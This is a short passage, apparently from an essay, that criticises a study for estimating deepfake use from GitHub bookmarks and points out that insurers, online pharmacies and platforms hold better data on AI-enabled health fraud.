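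Their measure of use is the weakest part. They estimated it from the number of people who had bookmarked eight deepfake programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A supplement seller who makes a fake doctor with a commercial video generator would not be counted. The count also covers deepfakes of every kind, including political and sexual ones, so it doesn't show which phase health fraud has reached.

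Health care has better measures of use than GitHub bookmarks, but private organizations hold most of them. Insurers know how many claims they receive, online pharmacies know how many prescriptions customers upload, and platforms know how often they show an advertisement. An insurer that investigated a random sample of claims every year could see whether the share of false claims was rising, but it would still have to work out which false claims involved AI.
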